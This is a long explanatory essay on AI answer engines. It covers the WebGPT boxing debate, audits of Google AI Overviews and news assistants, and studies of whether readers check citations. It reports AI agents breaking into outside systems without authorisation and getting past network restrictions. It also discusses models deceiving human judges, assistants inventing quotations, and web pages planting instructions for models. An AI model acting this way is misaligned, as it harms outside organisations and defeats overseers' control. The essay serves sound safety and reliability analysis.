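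This helps Hilton's research agenda more than it helps WebGPT. The judges' overall verdicts did not distinguish negligent falsehoods from other mistakes, or even from clumsy writing. So the system he had built largely lacked the part of the agenda that others were least likely to copy.

### The exchange on LessWrong

In August 2022 Hilton published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers debate. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, attacked WebGPT, and Christiano, who had left OpenAI, defended it.

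Habryka described WebGPT as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet" and called that about the worst direction for modern AI in terms of immediate risks. He worried that others would follow, and that later models would learn in a setting that allows permanent side effects and strongly rewards agency, meaning the pursuit of a goal through a series of actions. He did not think a model as weak as GPT-3 was dangerous with a browser.

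This description was inaccurate for WebGPT's best version, which was trained by imitation and used a reward model to select among its answers. But OpenAI did run reinforcement learning with live web access, and selection also favours whatever the reward model scores highly, although it doesn't change the weights. Christiano said the training rewarded the model according to people's judgements of its answers and browsing, not for obscure long-term effects on the internet. Habryka thought that made things worse, because a model rewarded for human approval might learn to deceive the people judging it.

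They also disagreed about boxing, which means limiting a model's contact with the outside world. Hilton had argued that only severe restrictions help and that those are too burdensome. Habryka thought this sounded like declining a safety measure because it was inconvenient, when OpenAI's job was to set an example. He thought milder restrictions could help too, by making it harder for a model to understand the world or learn how to manipulate people. He also believed many alignment plans involved containing imperfectly aligned systems while they helped with research, and he quoted an OpenAI post stating that AI systems doing alignment research would not need unrestricted internet access. Another participant objected that he had misread those plans and that hardly anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic seemed interested in extensive boxing.

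Christiano mainly replied that boxing gives up a lot of usefulness for very little safety. A developer who withholds the web needs a more intelligent model to do the same work, and Christiano considered intelligence the greater danger. He would rather have "dumber models doing more useful things". He argued that a model clever enough to be dangerous with a browser would very likely find another way to cause harm, particularly since developers would want to give it far more powerful opportunities than web access. If a laboratory relied on containment, a single leak could be catastrophic.

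The argument holds only if developers would make that exchange. They can also give a model web access and make it more intelligent, in which case the access adds to the risk. A third participant raised the related difficulty that intelligence is not a single quantity, so a boxed model might be brilliant at its task but lack much of the knowledge it would need to cause trouble.

Both men saw some value in finding problems early. Christiano said that if a successor to WebGPT cheated to get higher scores, researchers would learn a great deal from it with almost no direct harm. But Habryka wanted much stronger safeguards and a clear message that this kind of research should soon stop. He did not think OpenAI had sent that message.

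Their largest disagreement was about how much WebGPT would speed up AI development. Habryka counted it among the work that had most shortened the time until dangerous AI, partly because he expected it to raise the economic returns to AI drastically. Christiano attributed almost all acceleration to larger models and to products that bring in money, excitement and further investment. A browsing model might well lead to such a product, however, which would support Habryka's view. Christiano conceded that the best argument against WebGPT was the chance that it would draw more people into the field. He could imagine that publishing it had done more harm than good, though he did not think it had.

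Christiano said he would think very differently if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka suggested 1% as a starting point, since he estimated that the project occupied 4% to 5% of the research staff. Much of the gap came from what each was counting. Christiano explained that he meant direct risk, which he thought came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing them to the public. If indirect effects counted, including any help WebGPT gave to OpenAI's success, he would move his estimate back towards the project's share of the company's work.

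One participant had just learned that Facebook had given a language model search access about six months before WebGPT, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI was following the field. Another replied that Facebook's system only added documents to the prompt, while WebGPT could start new searches and click on links. This difference matters for judging the risk from agents, but much less for judging the claim that WebGPT revealed the commercial value of search.

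### Products, investment and ChatGPT

Habryka was right about the direction of the industry. Models that run their own searches became standard products, and OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning for deep research fits his phrase better than WebGPT's best version did. This does not show that the rest of the industry followed WebGPT, since Facebook and Google had each independently connected models to search.

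According to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, which Hilton approved before publication, he spent the first half of 2022 developing a chat version of WebGPT. The article says that when he left, he handed it to his co-author John Schulman and it "eventually became" ChatGPT, but does not specify whether code, training data or a trained model carried over. ChatGPT launched without web search or citations, so it lacked the features meant to let people check WebGPT's answers.

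If this account is right, it supports part of Habryka's argument, because a project with a safety motive helped produce an enormously successful product. But retrieval was not what made that product successful. Christiano replied that the same people would have got there anyway. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), which defended his early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), he said that Schulman had turned to language models after GPT-3's success and would obviously have built ChatGPT or something equally good.

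The same comments contain rough estimates of how much ChatGPT accelerated AI. A critic guessed that it had added about $10 billion to total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that and estimated that releasing ChatGPT shortened the time until AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most investment and estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates rest on other guesses. They also cover ChatGPT as a whole, so WebGPT can be responsible for only part of either effect.

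Microsoft's Bing Chat, also known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies soon after its launch. The critic called it "economically unviable" and suspected that Microsoft had trained it on sample conversations without RLHF, though this claim was another commenter's guess. If it was right, retrieval and a strong model were not enough for a successful product, and training on human preferences, which WebGPT had also used, mattered a great deal. Search also gave people a new way to interfere with the system, and some users tried to plant web pages that Bing would find and feed to the model.

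### Agents and outside systems in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. After further incidents, OpenAI announced a pause in much of the training, testing and operation in which its most capable models used tools.

These incidents do not show that WebGPT was to blame. WebGPT could search, read and follow links, whereas these agents were far more capable models that had tools for attacking computer systems and were being tested on that skill. OpenAI and its competitors had strong commercial reasons to build agents even without WebGPT. Blaming WebGPT would require evidence that these companies would otherwise have built such agents later or contained them better.

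The incidents are more informative about the general disagreement. Habryka had warned that training models to pursue goals through actions on the internet would become dangerous as they improved, and agents later took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. At least one of OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on its network access. This fits Christiano's view that a box gives little protection against a capable model, but it fits equally well with the view that OpenAI's box was poorly built. OpenAI's response counts somewhat against Christiano, because a company that pauses tool use at considerable cost evidently thinks that access matters. Testing his actual claim would require comparing equally useful systems, one more intelligent and the other with more access, and no developer has reported doing that.

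Hilton and Christiano both hoped to learn from failures while they did little harm, and that hope has been only partly fulfilled. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues described how a model might tamper with outside websites to improve its score, and asked for stricter proof of safety as models became more capable. OpenAI had this warning more than four years before its agents broke into another company's systems.

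## How often deployed systems are wrong or unsupported by their sources

In an audit, researchers type questions into a live product as a user would and check the answers, without seeing the index, the prompt or the model.

Auditors can check whether an answer is true and whether the page it cites supports it. They can also rate the source, since a shop's own returns page is better evidence of its policy than an old forum post. They can test whether a system declines to answer when it should by asking a question that no page answers.

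Auditors need an answer key to check whether an answer is true, so they tend to use questions with short, settled answers. They don't need a key to check whether the sources support an answer, so they can do this for any question and for every sentence of the answer. Credibility ratings usually apply to whole websites and can't identify a bad page on a good site.

An answer can pass all of these checks and still mislead. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get facts right but fail on context and judgement in ways that subtly legitimise conspiracy theories.

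In the best-known early audit of support, from 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang at Stanford had people check answers from Bing Chat, Perplexity and two smaller answer engines. Citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The second figure ignores sentences without a citation, so an answer with two soundly cited sentences and two uncited ones would score 100% on that measure but only 50% on the first. In 2025 Kevin Wu and colleagues tested medical questions and found that about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. The products in both audits have since changed a great deal, but the audits of 2026 also find that the share of responses not fully supported is higher than the share of statements that are unsupported.

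### Oumi's tests of AI Overviews

Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. It used the questions from SimpleQA, the short-answer factual test that both OpenAI and Kalai and colleagues had used on models. According to The Indian Express, which carried the Times report, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3.

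Oumi's software entered each question in a browser, expanded the overview and saved its text. It then opened the cited pages and extracted the passages that Google's links pointed to. One language model compared the answer with SimpleQA's key, and another, Oumi's own HallOumi++, checked whether the linked passages supported each sentence of the overview.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of AI Overviews with the correct answer rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers not fully backed by their links also rose, from 37% to 56%. As a share of all overviews, correct answers without full backing therefore rose from about 31% to 51%.

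| Overview | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully backed | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully backed | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Oumi puts the 40% figure at 39%, a difference that rounding could explain. Wrong answers fell by two fifths, but overviews that were both correct and supported by their links became less common.

Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but judged support on everything in the overview. If an overview correctly gives a singer's year of birth and links to a page that confirms it, but adds an unsupported remark about her first album, it counts as correct but "not fully backed". For the same reason, 91% overstates how many overviews were entirely true, because a false remark about the album would not have counted as an error.

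Oumi suggests that support fell because newer models that reason at length may hallucinate more. The overviews could also have become longer, giving each one more chances to include an unsupported sentence, or Google could have changed which passages it links to. Oumi's published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Google sometimes found relevant sources and still gave a wrong answer. It found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. Asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism page but named the Neuse instead of the Little River. Asked when the Bob Marley Museum opened, it answered 1987 instead of 1986. Its sources were a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

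### Google's objections and the automatic judges

A Google spokesman, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own corrected version of SimpleQA, which keeps about a quarter of the questions.

Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. That difference matters more at an error rate of 9% than at 50%, because if faults in the answer key accounted for three points, the true rate would be 6%. Such faults matter much less for the results on whether sources supported the answers, because Oumi checked the answers against the pages Google linked to.

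The objection that the test questions differ from typical searches is stronger. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed, and intended it for models without web access. An error rate on such questions is weak evidence of how often a search for a shop's opening hours goes wrong. But Oumi used the same questions both times, so their difficulty can't explain why accuracy rose while support from sources fell.

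Oumi's sample may also include overviews that most users would never have seen. When a search returned no overview, the software waited a minute and tried again, several times, and Google says it withholds overviews when it lacks confidence in them. Oumi also dropped an overview if even one of its links did not lead to a passage the software could find, so the results cover fewer overviews than the 4,326 searches.

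The judges were also language models, and they make mistakes. Oumi checked them by hand on small samples. In one sample of 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi++ had a false-positive rate of 0% and a false-negative rate of about 3%. Oumi used such rates to adjust its estimates, but 25 overviews are too few to show how the judge performs on unusual cases. Google can also return different overviews for identical searches seconds apart, so some results would change in a repeat test.

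### Claims in overviews of trending searches

Xu and colleagues audited AI Overviews on a more natural set of questions, 55,393 trending queries from March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. They had no answer key, so they measured whether the sources supported the overviews and how credible the sources were, but not whether the overviews were true.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single-fact claims, an average of 12.9 per overview. It then compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

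| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it in looser terms | 4.4% | The time at which the Oscars would end |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The year Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source describes a loop around it) |
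| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

Xu and colleagues count the last three groups as unsupported, which gives 11.0%. Most of these claims were missing from the sources rather than contradicted by them. The university's summary, WashU (2026), describes 4% of claims as contradicting the cited source, but in about a third of those cases the sources contradicted each other.

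The researchers call 11% an upper limit for two reasons. First, they did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, so a claim that came from a video appeared to have no source. The rate would fall to about 5.3% if those sites supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them. That assumption is very generous, since many of those claims conflicted with a page the researchers had read. Second, some pages changed before the researchers saved them. Only 48.2% of claims on climate queries appeared supported, mainly because people were asking about the weather and the forecasts had changed.

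The study's own validation suggests some error in the opposite direction. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and disagreed with two. Both had made a claim look better supported than it was, and one was among the 20 "clear" labels. Since more than four fifths of the claims were labelled "clear", even a small error rate in that group could add noticeably to the 11%, although the correct label for the mislabelled claim may only have been "vague". The model also missed about 17% of the facts when it split the overviews into claims, and nobody knows how well the pages supported those facts.

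Support was highest on some of the subjects where mistakes matter most, at 94.8% for health, 93.7% for politics and 91.8% for science. Excluding searches about weather, school closures and other fast-changing matters, support was between 85.9% and 94.8% in 18 of the 19 subject areas. Google's published policies suggest that it may apply stricter rules to sensitive subjects, but the health figure comes from only 74 overviews.

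### Whether the cited sites are credible

Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 with an index that combines ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.4. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, while sites linked on the first page of results for the same searches averaged 0.611. Half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14.2% of the overviews' citations.

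People pay most attention to the top of the page, however, and there the comparison comes out differently.

| Results compared with the overview | Overview's sources | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The overviews' average varies slightly between rows because each row includes only searches with scores on both sides.) On average, the overviews' sources are slightly less credible than the top search result but much more credible than the results at the bottom. The index had no score for about 40% of the citations and half of the ordinary links. One alternative index showed no significant difference between the two groups. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which sorted sites into broad classes, had found the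 overviews' sources less credible than search results.

Oumi found that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources for its questions. Facebook appeared in 7% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a gap too small to explain many errors. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of how well they supported the claims, which makes sense if the generator can misrepresent a good page as easily as a bad one.

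### How 56% and 11% can both be right

Oumi's 56% and Xu and colleagues' 11% count different things. The 56% is a share of answers, and a single unsupported statement is enough to include an answer in it. The 11% is a share of claims. As in OpenAI's tests on biographies, a low rate per claim becomes a high rate per answer. With about 13 independent claims in an overview, the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim would be:

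```
1 − (1 − 0.11)^13 = 1 − 0.22 = 0.78
```

The measured share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim was lower, at 58.1%, partly because unsupported claims tend to occur together. When the generator uses information from outside the cited pages, several claims in the same overview are likely to be unsupported. Short overviews also contain fewer claims that could be unsupported. The 4,350 overviews with any unsupported claim averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims, and 64 of them had no supported claims.

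Per answer, then, the two audits nearly agree. Part of that agreement is luck, because they differ threefold per claim.

| | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues, March and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Difficult facts from SimpleQA | Trending searches, half of them about sport |
| Text used to check support | The passages Google linked to | The full text of the cited pages, without social media |
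| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11.0% |
| Answers with at least one | 56% of the correct ones | 58.1% of all |

If each of Oumi's overviews had contained 13 independent claims, and each claim had a 33% chance of being unsupported, nearly every overview would have included at least one unsupported claim. With two independent claims per overview, 55% would have. The overviews were probably much shorter than 13 claims, or their unsupported claims were concentrated in fewer overviews.

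The audits check claims against different text, which probably explains much of the gap between their per-claim rates. Suppose Google links to the sentence with the shop's 14-day limit, and the overview also mentions a two-year warranty described further down the same page. Oumi would count the warranty as unsupported, and Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may use text beyond the linked passages. The audits also divide answers differently. Oumi describes judging whole sentences, so a sentence with three facts can fail because one is unsupported. Xu and colleagues would count one failure and two successes. The questions differ too, since SimpleQA asks about obscure facts that few pages cover, while dozens of news sites report on a trending match.

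Oumi's measure is closer to what a reader finds after clicking a link and reading the highlighted passage, while Xu and colleagues' measure suits a reader willing to search every cited page. Neither 33% nor 11% is an error rate, because a claim counted as unsupported under either measure may still be true.

### News questions

The largest audit with human judges was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions about news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added a slant.

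| Significant problems with | All | Gemini | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 45% | 76% | 36% | 37% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 72% | 24% | 15% | 15% |

The four assistants differed little in accuracy. Each had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of its answers, and the overall rate was 20%. Gemini came last when problems of all kinds were counted, because its links were often missing or wrong, and it raised the overall rate considerably. The other three averaged about 34% on that broader measure.

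The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives the rate as 45%. "Misrepresent" is too strong a word for that figure, because an answer could count towards it for lacking a link even if every fact in the answer was right. The 20% rate for accuracy problems is closer to what most people would understand by misrepresentation.

Outdated information was one of the most common faults. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three assistants named him as the current pope, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Excluding sourcing problems, the questions with the highest rates of significant problems concerned a possible trade war (48% of answers) and the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar (47%). The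 rate was 9% for a question about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in them, including quotations that the assistant appeared to have invented.

The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC test. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots' refusal rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained web search. NewsGuard linked the change to a rise in false answers. The drop in refusals resembles Joren and colleagues' finding that models abstain less when they have documents, though the chatbots changed in other ways during that year.

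Two features of the study limit what it shows about ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most people don't add and which may have made sourcing harder. The judges had the expertise to spot errors, but they worked for organisations that are asking regulators to act on AI companies' use of news, which gave them a reason to judge severely.

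The BBC repeated part of its earlier test, which allows a rough comparison over time. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 in mid-2025, a drop too large to be chance. The fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. The BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three assistants, so the comparison may understate how much the products improved. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) describes a Polish repeat of the study, presented in January 2026, which had similar results.

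### Finding the source of a quotation

A narrower test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, published in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, produced much worse scores. In February 2025, researchers gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the top three results.

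Across the 1,600 queries, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and xAI's Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot, by contrast, declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more articles than the free ones but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often. Grok 3 linked to an error page in response to 154 of its 200 queries.

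Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect pages for an index, so the tools could not be expected to find every article. The researchers criticized the tools for guessing instead of reporting that they could not find an article. OpenAI replied that it had worked with publishers to improve the accuracy of citations and would keep improving its search results. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. Neither company responded to the specific findings.

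The researchers acknowledge that this test doesn't measure the error rate for ordinary questions. Few people ask a chatbot to identify the source of a paragraph, and keyword search handles exact strings of words best. The researchers also ran each query only once. But the test isolates citation and abstention well because every excerpt had one correct source.

Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes an experiment by Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal. Every day in September 2025, he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec, with a link for each. Of the 839 links, 311 led to an article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary, or about one in six of all links. Roy was the only judge and used one prompt in one province, so his results are better evidence that links often failed than of the exact rate.

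### Legal research tools

Legal research tools test retrieval from a trusted collection. Companies such as LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters run these tools on their own databases of cases and statutes, so the answers don't draw on forum posts or fake reviews. In 2024 Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford wrote just over 200 legal questions, put them to three such tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

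| Tool | Hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 33% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 43% |

A tool could have a low hallucination rate and still not be useful. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or no answer to more than 60% of them.

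Thomson Reuters replied that in its own tests the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions customers ask. The Stanford questions were deliberately difficult and some had false premises, so both figures could be right, but outsiders could not check the company's. LexisNexis, which had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, said this was a promise about the citations, not a promise that every answer would be perfect. The Stanford researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real case that did not support it.

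All these tools have since changed, so the rates describe earlier versions. The study still shows that an index of reliable documents did not eliminate errors. A genuine case may have been overruled, or the generator may present one side's argument as the court's ruling. The study is also among the closest public evidence on enterprise chatbots, which outsiders usually cannot audit because they lack access to the documents.

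### Planted and optimised pages

Because answer engines read the web, people can write pages for them. Businesses have long adjusted their sites to rank higher in search results. In 2023 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for attempts to appear in generated answers. Google maintains that this is still ordinary search optimisation, while Microsoft uses the new term in its guidelines for Bing. In November 2025 Adobe announced that it would buy Semrush, which sells GEO tools, for $1.9 billion. Some marketers doubt that the tools work, because their results are inconsistent.

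An answer engine has to find a page and choose it over others, and the generator has to use its text, before the page can affect an answer. This is true whether or not the page's author is honest. An author can make it more likely by answering a common question in a short passage that makes sense on its own, or by getting other sites to mention the product. Much of this is harmless. If the headphone shop changed "Once opened, 14 days" to a full sentence about opened headphones, it would help both customers and answer engines.

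The maker of the fictional X200 headphones could also publish a favourable review that looks independent, or repeat a false claim on several sites so that it appears corroborated. These tactics are most likely to work on questions that few pages discuss, because the engine has few other pages to compare with the false ones. A page can also contain text addressed to the language model, such as an instruction to recommend a product. The model receives the page and the developer's instructions in the same prompt and does not always distinguish between them. Developers try to filter out such text and train models to ignore it, but neither method is completely reliable.

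Checking whether a source supports a claim does not detect a planted page. If the false review calls the X200 the quietest headphones on sale and the overview repeats this with a link to the review, both Oumi's judge and Xu and colleagues' would mark the claim as supported. Checking whether the claim is true could catch the error, but SimpleQA's questions are mostly about settled facts that nobody profits from misstating.

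Credibility scores help only with sites that have one. Google's overviews cite social media much less than the first page of results does, which makes it harder to get a planted claim cited just by posting it there. But more than half of the sites the overviews cited appeared only once in the 40 days of Xu and colleagues' audit. An obscure site with a planted page would probably be in that group, and its citation would quite possibly be among the 40% without a score.

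None of these audits measured how often manipulation succeeds. The trending searches included only 23 overviews on shopping, where sellers have the most to gain. To measure successful manipulation, auditors would need a large set of questions about products and services, an independent judgement of the right answers, and a record of who owns or paid for each cited page.

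## Whether readers check the answers, and what follows for false belief

A link to a source can expose a mistake only if someone opens it. Auditors open the links because that is their job, but most readers want an answer and may stop once they have one.

### How often people open the sources

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI Overview.

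| What people did next | After a page with an overview | After a page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | Does not apply |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Most of the others searched again or went to a site that was not in the results. Readers had several sources they could check, since 88% of the overviews cited at least three pages. Suppose 9% of overviews are wrong, as in Oumi's audit, and people open sources equally often whether an overview is right or wrong. Then 10,000 overviews would include 900 wrong ones, and readers would open a cited page for about nine of those. Readers may click more often when an answer looks odd, but probably not when a mistake is plausible.

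Pew repeated the March searches in April and assumed that people had seen the same results. It also counted clicks on only the first three sources in each overview, so the 1% figure may be a little low. Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the marketing trade site PPC Land.

Google also shows overviews mainly for full questions, and someone who types a question may want a single fact and never have planned to click. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the Pew data, adjusting for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. Pages with an overview still had about half the odds of a click. If a search had a 15% chance of a click without an overview, it would have about an 8% chance with one. This is close to the unadjusted difference, although the gap was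 narrower for longer searches. They make no claim about cause, because they only observed what people did.

The field experiment that Xu and colleagues cited does support a causal claim. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a computer and had them install an extension. For two weeks in early 2026, the extension removed every overview for 374 of them and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It left Google unchanged for 396 others. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

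| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |

The two groups behaved alike on searches without an overview, as they should if the extension changed nothing else. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page. A June 2026 revision of the paper put the fall in clicks at 39.8%, compared with 38% in the earlier draft.

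Agarwal and Sen recorded far more clicks than Pew. Their extension registered each click directly, while Pew had to match the next address a person visited against results it had collected weeks later. If the results had changed, Pew would have counted a click as a visit to some other site. Pew's click rates are therefore probably too low, but both studies found that people click much less when an overview appears.

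The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to Google's AI Mode for every query. Those who kept using it made 0.36 outside clicks per search, against 0.53 in the group with ordinary Google, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower on a five-point scale, PPC Land reports. Many dropped out or bypassed the extension, so the figures come from an unusual group. Participants also had not chosen AI Mode, which may suit some questions but annoy people when it answers all of them.

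Newer figures for all searches suggest that leaving without a click has become normal. In the first four months of 2026, up to 68% of American Google searches ended without a visit to a public website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Not all of these people needed to open a page. Someone looking up the time in Tokyo would gain nothing from it, and someone who doubts an answer may check it by searching again.

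### Whether citations make people trust an answer

Citations could do harm if people take their presence as proof. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this in March 2024 with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had no citations, one citation or five. For some people the cited pages were relevant, while for others the software picked them at random from earlier participants' questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their trust in the answers at an average of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

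After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. That would leave random citations about 0.13 points above none. Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weak. The only direct test they report covers answers whose random citations people had checked, and these scored no higher than answers without citations. They also treat one person's ten ratings as independent, which makes every effect look more certain than it is.

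People checked the citations on 9.8% of the answers that had them. Checking meant only resting the mouse on the citation number to see the web address, so even fewer people may have read a source. People tended to have less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because doubt had led them to check. People who found an irrelevant address did not rate the chatbot's later answers lower.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) took the text of nine Google overviews from January 2024, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and varied only how it looked. 4,927 American adults rated the answers for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales. Adding links to sources significantly raised trust and people's willingness to share the answer. Trust did not fall when Li and Aral replaced a link with a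 broken or invented one.

Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust whether or not they are valid. But they replaced only one link per answer, so people may have overlooked one bad link among several good ones. People might trust an answer less if all its links were bad. Two of the nine original answers also already had faulty references, which Li and Aral left unchanged. With nearly 5,000 participants, even a small effect can be statistically significant, and the links had a clear effect on trust for only three of the nine questions.

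Links made people click more and spend longer on the answers. Li and Aral also tested marking some claims in orange where web sources conflicted with them, and in one version they marked well-supported claims in green as well. Both versions lowered trust. Lower trust may be the right response to a doubtful claim, and Li and Aral cite earlier work in which such highlighting alerted shoppers to possibly misleading information. But a company that wants people to trust its answers has a reason to add links and leave out the warnings.

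So a customer of the headphone shop who reads "Yes, you can return them within 30 days" may well trust the answer more because it links to the returns page, even though that page contradicts it.

### Whether people end up better informed

*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) measured what people believed after researching a health question, which trust ratings do not show. The trial was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance. Each of 261 people had to find out whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. According to reviews of the medical evidence, only melatonin works.

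One group searched with ordinary links. A second group also had an overview that researchers had instructed a Gemini model to write from search results but get wrong. A third group had the same false overview and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources without answering the question.

| Group | People | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result | Confidence, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
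| Links only | 88 | 65.9% | 85.2% | 5.33 |
| False overview | 81 | 43.2% | 64.2% | 5.27 |
| False overview and coach | 92 | 52.2% | 42.4% | 5.08 |

The false overview lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points but left people just as confident. The coach may have helped a little, but the study was too small to establish that. People who used the coach spent about three minutes chatting and opened the fewest pages. Across all three groups, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who did not. But they chose to open it, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

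Every overview in the trial was false, so the result doesn't show whether overviews mislead people on balance. That depends on how often they are wrong and how much the right ones help. If *e* is the share of overviews that are wrong and *c* is the share of people who answer correctly after seeing a right one, then:

```
share of people who answer correctly = (1 − e) × c + e × 43.2%
```

At an error rate of 9%, overviews would do better than plain links if *c* were above 68.1%, so correct overviews would have to improve on links by only a little over two points to make up for the wrong ones. At an error rate of 30%, *c* would have to exceed 75.6%. Both thresholds seem achievable, since a third of the people with plain links got the answer wrong, but Bink and colleagues did not measure *c*. The 9% figure also does not come from questions about medical treatments.

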